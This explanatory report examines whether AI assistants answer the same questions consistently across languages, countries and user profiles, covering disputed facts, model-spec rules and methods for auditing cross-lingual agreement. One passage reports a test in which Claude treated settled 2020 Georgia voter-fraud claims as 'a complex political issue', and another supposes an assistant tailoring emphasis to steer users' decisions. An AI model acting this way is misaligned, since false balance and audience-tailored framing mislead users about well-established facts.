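Unlike a map, an assistant can explain a dispute in words. "Who owns Kashmir?" contains at least three questions, and each has an answer that is correct everywhere. India, Pakistan and China each govern part of the region. India claims all of it, and Pakistan claims most of it. The Line of Control, which India and Pakistan agreed on in 1972, separates the parts they govern, but neither accepts it as a final border. The assistant can report all this without adopting any country's claim, and an Indian and a Pakistani can both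 check it without giving up their own view of who should own the territory.

"Is Taiwan a country?" is a harder case, because people often want a yes or a no. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency. The People's Republic of China claims it but has never governed it, and only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with it. Informed people rarely dispute these facts, but they disagree about what the word "country" requires. The Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty among American states, lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Taiwan has a strong case by that standard. Its case is much weaker under a rival theory in international law, which holds that a state exists only if other states recognise it. An assistant can give the same explanation to users in Taipei, Beijing and Toronto. If it said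 "yes" in one city and "no" in another, it would be adopting whichever claim was locally popular.

For disputed territory, it works well to report who claims what, because claims and recognition are part of what "status" means. This works less well when the claims are about a fact that doesn't depend on them, such as a death toll. "The government says 40 people died, and researchers say 300" reports both claims accurately, but Amina also needs to know which count is better.

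### Disputed numbers

Death tolls can differ for good reasons. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official toll stayed at 64 for months, mostly people whose death certificates linked their deaths to the storm. In early 2018, a Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households, and in May it estimated that about 4,645 more people than normal had died by the end of 2017. In August, George Washington University researchers compared recorded deaths with the number expected without a hurricane. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, and Puerto Rico's government adopted that number.

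These figures conflict less than they seem to. The first counts deaths that a doctor attributed to the storm, while the others also include people who died because, for example, a power outage stopped their medical equipment. The Harvard survey was small, and its 95% confidence interval, 793 to 8,498, includes 2,975. But a user who reads only "64" will have a very different idea of the disaster from one who reads only "4,645".

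It also helps here to expand "How many people died?" into "How many more people died than expected, up to what date, and according to whom?" Two users who ask on the same day should get the same figures, with the same account of what each figure includes and how uncertain it is. If they ask a month apart, the figures may differ because the evidence has changed. Dating the figures lets users see why theirs don't match.

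### Settled findings

Listing rival claims is misleading when the evidence is strong and nearly all of it supports the same conclusion. For example, the Earth is round, and vaccines do not cause autism. A child and a biologist may need different explanations of the vaccine example, but neither should be led to think that researchers are evenly divided.

False balance also affects political facts. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in the 2020 presidential election "a complex political issue". The dispute was political, but several official reviews had already examined the allegations and upheld Joe Biden's victory there.

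Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, now addresses this kind of mistake. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with deep political disagreements. Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not share its opinions on divisive political issues. This restraint applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people will not like it. By that standard, the Georgia answer was wrong to be even-handed, because the evidence was clear.

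The hard part is deciding when evidence is clear. The shape of the Earth is an easy case, but a finding that most specialists accept on the basis of a few studies is harder. The assistant can present such a finding and state how strong the evidence is, and neither should change with the user's country or politics.

### Questions of value

Amina wants a trial and Dana prefers an amnesty. They may still disagree after learning everything about the shooting, because Amina gives more weight to justice for the dead and Dana gives more to peace. An assistant doesn't have to tell them which option is right, but it should give both women the same death toll, the same account of who gave the order and a fair description of the main arguments.

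Many questions combine facts and values. Whether the shooting was justified depends partly on whether any protesters were armed, which is a matter of evidence, and partly on when a state may use deadly force. The assistant can give everyone the same answer to the factual part and then explain how people with different principles judge the rest. If Boris asks what his religion teaches about amnesties, his answer can differ from Clara's because he has asked a different question. The assistant should not assume from his name or country that he wants a religious answer.

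The 2025 Model Spec takes a similar approach, with one exception. On moral questions, the assistant should generally give relevant context, including laws and cultural views, without taking a side. But when a practice clearly violates basic human rights, as genocide and slavery do, the assistant should say that it is wrong. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) adds that models should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. A student can therefore get the best case for an amnesty if she asks for it, and she will know the answer is one-sided because she requested one side.

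### May tone change if substance does not?

OpenAI's rule that the assistant may change its tone but not the substance of its answers covers all these cases, and OpenAI also applies it to localization. In the 2025 Model Spec, the rule follows largely from a principle called "Assume an objective point of view". Under this principle, the assistant should use neutral language, present the strongest argument on each side of a disagreement, and give each view attention in proportion to its support. It should therefore not give equal space to a well-supported death toll and a badly supported one.

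The Spec enforces the rule by ranking its instructions. Style is a "guideline", the weakest level. Objectivity and truthfulness are one level higher, so only explicit instructions can override them. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization and localization may never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI has also promised not to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in those products. Outside developers do not have to make the same promises.

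OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with one built around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but the rule seems to have survived. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), describes objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not pick one by guessing what the user would like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and likewise found that such defaults still give way only to explicit instructions.

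The rule is easy to apply when an assistant can change its tone without changing the substance. It can be gentle with a woman whose brother died in the square, be brisk with a journalist, and use simple words with a child, while telling all three that about 300 people died. The rule is harder to apply when emphasis alone changes what a reader concludes.

In October 1995 British regulators warned, correctly, that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000, but many women heard only that it had doubled and stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. An assistant that told one woman "double" and another "one extra case in 7,000" would be giving them different information, though both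 statements are accurate. The first woman would not learn the starting risk, which she needs to judge whether "double" is a lot, and the rule already forbids that omission.

Emphasis can change people's decisions even when no facts are left out. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation, and others read the equivalent, that 10 of every 100 die. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. An assistant that used the first wording for cheerful users and the second for anxious ones would, by most definitions, be changing only its tone, but it would still push the two groups towards different treatments. A quiz on the facts might not reveal any difference between the groups. The safest answer tells everyone both that 90 survive and that 10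 die.

That solution doesn't work for every kind of emphasis, because an answer has to begin somewhere and cannot include everything. An assistant should change its emphasis when a user's circumstances make a fact more useful to them, but not when they only make it more welcome. A pregnant woman who asks about a painkiller should read the warning about pregnancy first because it bears on her decision, while a man who asks about the same drug may not need it at all. Amina's admiration for her government doesn't change which facts are relevant to how many people died, so it gives the assistant no reason to put the official figure first.

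This test still leaves room for judgement. A soldier's mother and a protester's mother might both ask what happened in the square, and each might reasonably want more detail about her own child's side. An assistant could give each of them that detail, as long as it tells both who fired first and how many people died. Guidance would be most useful in cases like this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

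Nobody yet knows how well assistants follow the rule when people ask about elections. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III at MIT are studying how the answers vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, because they were still working out how to analyse the answers with enough statistical rigour.

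## How can agreement between answers be measured?

An assistant can give the same person different answers when she asks the same question twice, which is one reason the MIT researchers' task is hard. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from several likely ones, and the choice is partly random. If Amina reads 40 and Clara reads 300, the cause could be the language, the law or chance. An audit, which tests an assistant from outside by asking it controlled questions and comparing the answers, has to separate these causes.

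### The steps of an audit

An auditor starts with questions whose answers she has already checked. For a shooting with two reported death tolls, for example, she decides in advance that a full answer gives both and explains why the higher one has more support. Without this step, she can tell that two answers differ but not which one is better. She should also include some questions whose answers ought to differ by place, such as those about registration deadlines.

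She then writes several equivalent wordings of each question in each language, since a small change of phrase can change an answer and she might mistake that for an effect of language. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, wrote five wordings for each type of question and picked one at random for every run.

Next the auditor changes one condition at a time. Amina and Clara differ in both language and country, so comparing their answers cannot show whether language or country caused a difference. Amina and Boris ask in the same language from different countries, so a difference between their answers suggests that the country matters. To study the effect of memory, she can give two accounts in the same place different stored profiles and ask the same question from each.

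A researcher asks every version of a question many times. Manev put each question to four models ten times at each of two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The study of airstrike death tolls used 50 repetitions.

Before comparing the answers, the auditor has to reduce them to claims. "About 300 people were killed" and "the dead numbered roughly 300" should count as the same answer, in any language. Manev had another model, GPT-5.1, pick out the answer in each reply and put it into a standard English form, without considering whether it was true. For longer replies, the auditor needs a checklist. For the shooting, she could record whether the reply gives the official toll, whether it gives the independent one, who produced each, and which it presents as better supported.

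### Comparing the answers

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. Let p₁ be the share of English answers that give the first possible answer, p₂ the share that give the second, and so on, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the same shares in German. Then:

agreement = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. In English the assistant gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. In German it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

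| Pair of answers | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English and German | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 | 58% |
| Two in English | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 82% |
| Two in German | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 52% |

When one person asks in English and the other in German, their answers disagree 42% of the time (first row). Two people who both ask in German get disagreeing answers even more often, so the 42% can't all be due to language. The fair comparison is with the average of the two same-language rows, which is 67% agreement, or 33% disagreement. The difference of 9 points is the part due to language rather than random sampling.

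The shortfall has a simple general form:

shortfall = ½ × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …]

This measure is zero only when the assistant gives each answer as often in one language as in the other. When the auditor estimates the same-language rows from real samples, she must not pair an answer with itself, because such a pair always matches and would inflate the baseline.

Jensen–Shannon distance compares the two sets of shares directly. It uses their average, m₁ = (p₁ + q₁) / 2 and so on, as a reference:

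distance = √( ½ × [p₁ log₂(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/m₂) + …] + ½ × [q₁ log₂(q₁/m₁) + q₂ log₂(q₂/m₂) + …] )

Each bracket measures how far one language's answers depart from the average mix, which in the example is 75% A and 25% B. The English bracket comes to 0.105 and the German one to 0.078. Their mean is about 0.091, and the distance is the square root of that, or about 0.30. The distance is 0 if the two languages have identical shares of each answer and 1 if they have no answer in common.

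The distance is more sensitive to rare answers than the shortfall in pairwise agreement is. If there are only two possible answers, and one has a 45% share in one language and a 55% share in the other, the shortfall is 1 point and the distance is 0.085. If the shares are 0% and 10% instead, the shortfall is still 1 point, but the distance is 0.23. The distance is therefore better at flagging a claim that appears occasionally in one language and never in another. Pairwise agreement is easier to explain, because it is the chance that two people get the same answer.

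### How much of the difference is chance?

Random variation also affects the distance and can make it large when samples are small. Suppose an auditor asks an English question ten times and gets A every time, then asks it ten more times and gets nine As and one B. The distance between the two batches is 0.23, even though neither the question nor the assistant has changed.

Manev found that the average distance between languages ranged from 0.13 for questions about capital cities to 0.41 for questions about people's occupations, but did not compare two batches of answers in the same language. Manev argues that the differences are not sampling noise because the pattern was the same at both temperatures. However, sampling noise could also produce that pattern. A person's occupation has more plausible descriptions than a country's capital, so two batches of answers about occupations will tend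 to differ more even within one language, at either temperature. Some of the distance probably does come from language, and a second batch in each language would show how much.

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gap comes from random variation. They asked five models questions drawn from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, such as a Hindi page about the sports organisation Kreeda Bharti. They put each question to the models in the page's language and in eleven others, including Hebrew, ten times each. If a model was only less sure of the fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should scatter around the Hindi answer, so averaging them should close the gap. Averaging should not help if the model lacked the fact in Hebrew, because its answers would centre on something wrong.

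Averaging mostly closed the gap between languages. Piratla and colleagues estimate that the gap was due to scatter in about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and about 95% of those in a multiple-choice test. The Wikipedia estimate depends on a program that turns each answer into numbers and measures how close the meanings are, so it could miss a small difference, such as one between two similar names. Even so, an audit that asks each question only once would count a lot of scatter as missing knowledge.

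The worked example has the same pattern, since A is the most common answer in both languages and the German answers are only more scattered. If the assistant answered the German question 11 times and reported the majority, it would say A about 75% of the time. With 101 answers it would say A about 98% of the time, and the gap would almost disappear without the assistant learning anything new. But ordinary users ask once, and someone asking in German gets B four times as often as someone asking in English. The 9-point shortfall is therefore a real difference in what people read, even if fixing it is easier than retraining the model.

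Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the chance from a model's answers, because the model then nearly always picks its likeliest next word, but Piratla and colleagues found that this can introduce errors of its own. For example, Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. At the normal temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years that averaged 1991.7, with a typical spread of about eight years, but at zero it always gave 1986. An auditor who used that setting would see a perfectly stable answer and conclude that the model had learned the wrong year. Ordinary users of an app also do not normally choose that setting.

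### Agreement on a falsehood

Pairwise agreement and Jensen–Shannon distance take no account of truth. Some researchers designed their measures that way on purpose. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model stores a fact once for all its languages, and a shared mistake is evidence that it does. Their measure, RankC, starts from a fixed list of N possible answers to each question, about ten on average. The researchers rank the list by how probable the model finds each answer, once in each language, and compare the rankings from the top down:

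P@j = (number of answers that appear in both top-j lists) / j

wⱼ = e^(N − j) / (e^(N − 1) + e^(N − 2) + … + e^0)

score = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

RankC is the average score over all questions. The weights, w, fall quickly, so the score depends mostly on the first few places in the ranking.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the measure with the original language of *The Godfather* and three possible answers. In English the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian. In Spanish it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top answers match, so P@1 is 1. Only one of the top two answers appears in both lists, so P@2 is ½. All three answers appear in both lists, so P@3 is 1. Weighting these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The score is high even though the model's top answer is wrong in both languages, since the film is in English.

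RankC mostly measures whether the top answers match. With ten possible answers, a question scores at least 0.79 if they do and at most 0.37 if they don't. Qi and colleagues applied it to 6,792 questions in 17 languages and 3,070 questions in 53 languages. Researchers still use it, for example in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). It is less useful for auditing a commercial assistant because, as Piratla and colleagues point out, leading companies do not release the probabilities behind their models' answers. RankC also cannot account for an answer that is missing from the list of possible answers.

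*Fair Fact-Checking* avoids this problem with directional consistency, the share of facts answered correctly in English that are also answered correctly in another language. In the worked example, if A is true, a German user gets 60% right of the facts an English user gets right, while a second English user would get 90%. If B is true, the German user gets 40% right and the second English user only 10%. Pairwise agreement is 58% and the distance is 0.30 in both cases, but German speakers are worse off in the first and better off in the second.

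Directional consistency needs a baseline too. The eight models in *Fair Fact-Checking* had to call each claim true or false. Of the claims they judged correctly in English, they got an average of 15.7% wrong in another language and kept 84.3%. Random guessing in the other language would keep 50%, so the result is less impressive than it would be on open questions, where a guess is rarely right. The worst performer, Mistral-7B, kept 71.5%.

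### Separating consistency from accuracy

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* describes a way to check whether a new method raises agreement only by raising accuracy. It sorts every pair of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. It then works out how often the new method's answers would agree if the agreement rate within each group had stayed the same and only the sizes of the groups had changed:

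expected agreement = sum over the groups of (old agreement rate in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

Suppose that, with the old method, two right answers always agree, a right and a wrong answer never agree, and two wrong answers agree 20% of the time. With the new method, both answers are right in 60% of pairs, only one is right in 20%, and both are wrong in 20%. At the old agreement rates, we would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 64% of the new pairs to agree. If 70% actually agree, accuracy cannot explain the extra 6 percentage points.

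The paper applied this to methods that let a model work through a question in other languages before it answers.

| Method, compared with answering directly | Agreement before | Expected from better accuracy | Observed | Beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | 49.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 1.7 points |
| Reason in a language the model chooses | 49.8% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 4.3 points |
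| Reason in many languages and take a vote | 49.8% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 6.0 points |

Voting raised agreement by 24.3 points, and better accuracy accounts for 18.3 of them. The remaining 6 points are statistically significant. Among pairs in the same group, the odds that two answers agreed were about 2.4 times as high with voting as without it.

The extra agreement is less clearly good news. In the invented example, right answers already agreed every time and a right answer could never match a wrong one, so the 6 points can only come from pairs of wrong answers. Half of those pairs now match, compared with a fifth before. The same logic applies to real questions with one correct answer, unless loose marking treats two right answers as different or a right and a wrong answer as the same. In the paper, consistency has value apart from accuracy because predictable answers help people who build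 software on a model, but for someone who wants to know how many people died, only the 18-point gain matters.

### Count refusals separately

Treating a refusal as a right or wrong answer can mislead an auditor, because it is neither. Suppose an assistant refuses Amina eight times out of ten and gives her a full answer twice, while Clara gets a full answer every time. If the auditor drops the refusals, their answers agree 100% of the time. If the auditor counts refusals as ordinary answers, agreement falls to 20%, but the auditor can't tell from that figure whether Amina got false answers or no answer the other eight times.

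Assistants also decline because they do not know the answer, and some do so more readily than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

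Suppose an auditor asks two models about 100 facts that neither knows, putting each question in two languages. One model is Astra, and the other is a hypothetical, more cautious model that guesses only 5% of the time. For simplicity, each model guesses independently in each language. Astra declines in both languages on about 17 of the facts and the cautious model on about 90. If two refusals count as agreement, the cautious model looks extremely consistent, mostly because it refuses to answer. If the auditor leaves out every pair with a refusal, she still has about 35 pairs for Astra but probably none for the cautious model. Her ranking of the two models would depend on how she scores refusals rather than on what the models know.

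A better report gives the share of questions answered in each language, then the agreement and accuracy of those answers. It should also give a separate figure for each reason a question went unanswered. "I don't know", a refusal to discuss politics, a fixed message from a filter and a technical error all leave Amina without a number, but they have different causes and remedies. The test of Spanish-language election questions had a single figure for refusals, errors and missing answers, so readers can't tell which of these a Spanish speaker was most likely to get.

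### Mistakes in the test itself

An audit's own translations can create the differences it finds between languages. The standard Polish version of the claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* fills in templates without changing noun endings, which produces sentences like "Chorwacja graniczy z Bułgaria" that are obviously ungrammatical to a Polish speaker. A model that does worse on such a sentence may be reacting to the bad Polish. Manev found wrong answers and mistranslations in an existing set of multilingual questions, then rebuilt the set in six languages that the project could check at a native or near-native level.

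Software can fail less visibly. While preparing *Fair Fact-Checking*, the researchers found that one model was running with the wrong tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces the model can process. The tokeniser silently deleted every character outside the Latin alphabet, so all the Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions reached the model as the same empty text. If the researchers had missed the error, it would have looked like a huge gap between languages. They now convert every question into pieces and back again, and start the test only if the text comes back unchanged.

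The grading can also go wrong. Most large audits use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies in a dozen languages. Piratla and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found that it made slightly more errors outside English, which alone would produce a small gap between languages. They therefore repeated the analysis on questions whose answer is a year, about 18% of the Wikipedia set, because a simple program can grade these by looking for the right four digits.

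*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* used Gemini 2.5 Flash both as a judge and as one of the six models it tested, so the judge could share the mistakes of a model it was grading. Its researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions in various languages and found them all correct, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Such errors would matter little if they affected every method and language equally, but otherwise they could matter for the smallest gain in the table, 1.7 points.

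Even a perfect judge needs rules about how precise an answer must be. If an assistant says "Islam" in one language and "Sunni Islam" in another, the auditor has to decide whether these match. Under Manev's rules for judging correctness, a broader answer counts as correct for a religion or an occupation but not for a capital or a country. An auditor of death tolls has to make similar decisions about "hundreds", "about 300" and "between 280 and 320", and should do so before seeing which assistant gives which answer.

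Finally, researchers usually test a different product from the one people use. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* sent its questions through developer interfaces, which let a program query the model directly, and Piratla and colleagues tested models without internet search. Testing the model alone is a sensible way to study what it has learned, but it can miss the effects of everything an app adds. Amina's app adds a system prompt, search results, her stored memories and perhaps a filter for her country. When Anthropic raised this objection to the election test, the researchers appropriately pointed to comparable results on the web.

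### An audit of users, languages and countries

A full audit of the shooting and similar questions would use the consumer app, with new accounts and local testers in each country. Rerouting a connection from abroad may not be enough, because the assistant may also detect location from the account or the phone. The audit could cover two languages, Amina's and English, in all three countries, with three kinds of account: one with no stored memory, one whose memory records admiration for Amina's government, and one whose memory records opposition to it. Asking 200 questions ten times each in all 18 conditions (2 × 3 × 3) would produce 36,000 answers per assistant, about a quarter of the number the researchers collected for the American midterms.

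Each comparison then changes one thing.

| Comparison | What changes | What a gap beyond chance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clara in English and in Amina's language | Language | Training data, or search results in that language |
| Amina and Boris, same language, no memory | Country | Local law, filters or search results |
| Amina with admiring and with critical memories | Stored profile | Personalization |
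| The app and the developer interface, same question | The product around the model | System prompt, search or filters |
| Two of Clara's own answers in English | Nothing | This is the baseline for chance |

Because the design includes every combination, it can also detect effects that appear only when two factors change together. For example, a filter in Amina's country might react to the name of the square in the national language but not in English. Someone who changed only the language and then only the country, each time starting from Clara's position, would miss this effect.

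About half of the 200 questions should be about uncontroversial facts, such as the length of a river or the year a bridge opened. If agreement between languages falls 9 points below the baseline both on these questions and on questions about massacres, the assistant is probably just weaker in one language. If it falls 2 points below on the uncontroversial questions and 20 points below on massacres, politics is a more likely explanation, though the auditor must check that the two sets of questions are equally hard. She should run all the conditions over the same few days, in mixed order, because companies can update a model without announcing it. She should also calculate her margin of error from the variation between questions, because asking one question ten times improves the estimate for that question but gives hardly any information about the others.

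Existing benchmarks (standard, shared sets of test questions) cover little of this design. Their questions are mostly short and uncontroversial. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, nearly three-quarters of the 1,500 claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. RankC's questions cover up to 53 languages, and MuBench, a 2026 benchmark that *Fair Fact-Checking* cites, covers 61. Manev used 6 languages, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* used 17 across two sets of questions, and *Fair Fact-Checking* used 8. *Fair Fact-Checking* warns that the gap is probably largest in the languages it left out. None of these three studies varied the user's stored profile or country, or tested a consumer app.

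Short-answer tests also cannot detect most omissions, because they check for a single answer. Manev told each model to give exactly one correct answer, even for people with more than one citizenship. The chess champion Boris Spassky was born in the Soviet Union and later became a French citizen, so a model that says "Russia" in English and "France" in Spanish may be leaving something out each time without saying anything false. For the shooting, a short-answer test would have to accept either 40 or 300 as the toll, or ask separately what the government said and what the researchers counted. An assistant could answer both questions correctly in every language and still mention only the official figure when Amina asks how many people died.

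## Why does the language of a question change the answer?

An assistant can name a country's capital correctly in English and get it wrong in Japanese. The language of the question can affect what the assistant recalls from its training and, if it searches, which pages it finds.

### Facts a model has but fails to produce

A language model turns the words of a question into activations, lists of numbers that it passes from one layer of its network to the next. In the middle layers, questions that mean the same thing tend to produce similar activations whatever their language, so the model can use a fact it learned in English to answer in Japanese. The last layers turn the result into words. The model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, but it can also know the fact and still fail to answer correctly in a particular language. If asked in Japanese for the capital of France,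 it may not connect the name "Furansu" with what it knows about France, or it may find the answer but fail to produce the Japanese word for Paris.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages to measure how closely recall depends on names. They separately asked each model to translate the two names in each fact, such as France and Paris. For every pair of languages, they compared how often a model translated the names correctly with how consistently it recalled the facts. They defined consistency as the number of facts a model got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in at least one. The correlation was above 0.7 for the name in the question and above 0.5 for the name in the answer, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

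A model that has read little Greek may simply do everything badly in Greek, so the results for individual facts are stronger evidence. When a model could not translate either name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. But knowing the names is not enough. Google's Gemma 12B could translate at least one name in more than 99% of cases, yet it got only 64% of the facts right in both languages.

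The best evidence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues added the country's English name in brackets, as in "Furansu (France)", and left the rest of the question in its original language. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 56% in OLMo 13B, a model trained mostly on English, and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 12B. The brackets contain no information about capitals, so OLMo must already have held many of the facts it now produced.

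*Fair Fact-Checking* estimates how much of the performance gap between languages comes from missing knowledge. It scores each model by the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The eight models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other seven languages. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify true claims using activations from the middle of each model, and it scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the gap comes from weaker information inside the model, and the rest from the model's failure to use the information it has. The most extreme case was Llama-3B in Arabic, which scored 0.523, close to guessing, while the classifier scored 0.871 on the same claims.

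The classifier learned from claims labelled true or false, so it may pick up patterns the model never uses. But the result is consistent with the work of Piratla and colleagues, who found that most of the gap in their tests came from answers varying around the right one.

The gap was also much smaller in most of the larger models. It was 0.130 in Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but 0.014 in Llama-70B and 0.006 in Qwen-32B. For well-documented facts, language probably matters less in today's leading assistants than the averages suggest. But a large model can still score poorly in a particular language, as DeepSeek-67B did in Arabic (0.642).

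### When the assistant has to search

A model cannot recall an event that happened after its training ended. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on news that was mostly less than a day old. On each of fourteen days in February 2026, they used that day's articles from six regional BBC services to generate 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the service's language. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Without search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

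The chatbots answered 79.3% of the questions correctly in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Even without GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six chatbots, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and between 5% and 8% in the other languages. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in English, so the chatbots did not do much worse in every language other than English.

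Most of the mistakes occurred because the chatbot hadn't found a useful page. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no relevant page, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. It had misread a correct source in only 3.3%.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%. The chatbot found an English-language shipping site that gave a range of 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The researchers marked this wrong, although the two figures may cover different years or groups of sailors. A Hindi speaker received the English-language figure without learning that a Hindi article gave a different one.

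Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site. It received 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for aajtak.in, the leading site that publishes mainly in Hindi. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received 5.4%, while the most-cited Russian outlet, RBC, received 2.2%.

English sources probably don't fully explain the Hindi gap. The chatbots also relied on them in Russian, Arabic and Turkish, where accuracy was nearly as high as in English, and even the most-cited site supplied only a small share of the citations. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search systems index less Hindi text and handle different spellings of Hindi names poorly. BBC Hindi also ran more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots did poorly on in every language, but Hindi still lagged when the researchers compared education stories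 alone. Stanford HAI notes that every query came from a server in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, so a user in Delhi might get better results.

The study measures how well chatbots tell each audience its own news. It never used the same question in two languages, so it doesn't show how often a Hindi speaker and an English speaker would get different answers about the same event.

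### Wars and disputed history

When people disagree about an event, the available texts about it may differ between languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel investigated why GPT-3.5 gave death tolls about a third lower in the attacker's language. The amount of text in each language does not seem to explain it. Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic, and Turkish has far more than Kurdish, but GPT-3.5 gave the lower toll in the attacker's language in both conflicts.

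The researchers found two likely causes. The model's tolls were too high probably because it attached numbers from deadlier and more famous attacks, or running totals for a whole conflict, to the strike in the question. Exaggerated reporting does not explain the high tolls, since the figures in Arabic news reports matched an international database of conflict deaths. In Turkish news, the researchers found a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes. With so little material, the model often denied that a strike had happened or described something else. Asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it repeatedly mentioned 13 Turks whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed in a cave in 2021. If a denial counts as zero deaths, the average gap between the languages grows from a third to more than half.

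The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, describes the Arabic tolls as 34% higher than the Hebrew ones. The paper reports that the Hebrew tolls were 34% lower, which is a bigger difference. If the toll is 100 in Arabic and 66 in Hebrew, the Arabic toll is about 52% higher.

Newer research shows that the language of a question still affects answers about war, but much of it measures slant. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half favouring Russia's position and half Ukraine's. The study scored their answers from −100 (full agreement with Ukraine) to 100 (full agreement with Russia). The score was −70 in Ukrainian and −45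 in Russian, so the models favoured Ukraine in both languages, but less strongly in Russian.

Across countries, the balance in the official languages followed political divisions. It leaned further towards Ukraine where governments had given Ukraine more aid relative to their economies (a correlation of −0.71), and further towards Russia where the public viewed Russia more favourably (0.57). Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text could be responsible, but did not trace any. Models' weaker performance in some languages may also contribute. The balance closest to neutral, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text. A model that processes a language poorly may give statements middling scores, which would look like a shift towards Russia. That can't explain the result in Russian, which models handle well.

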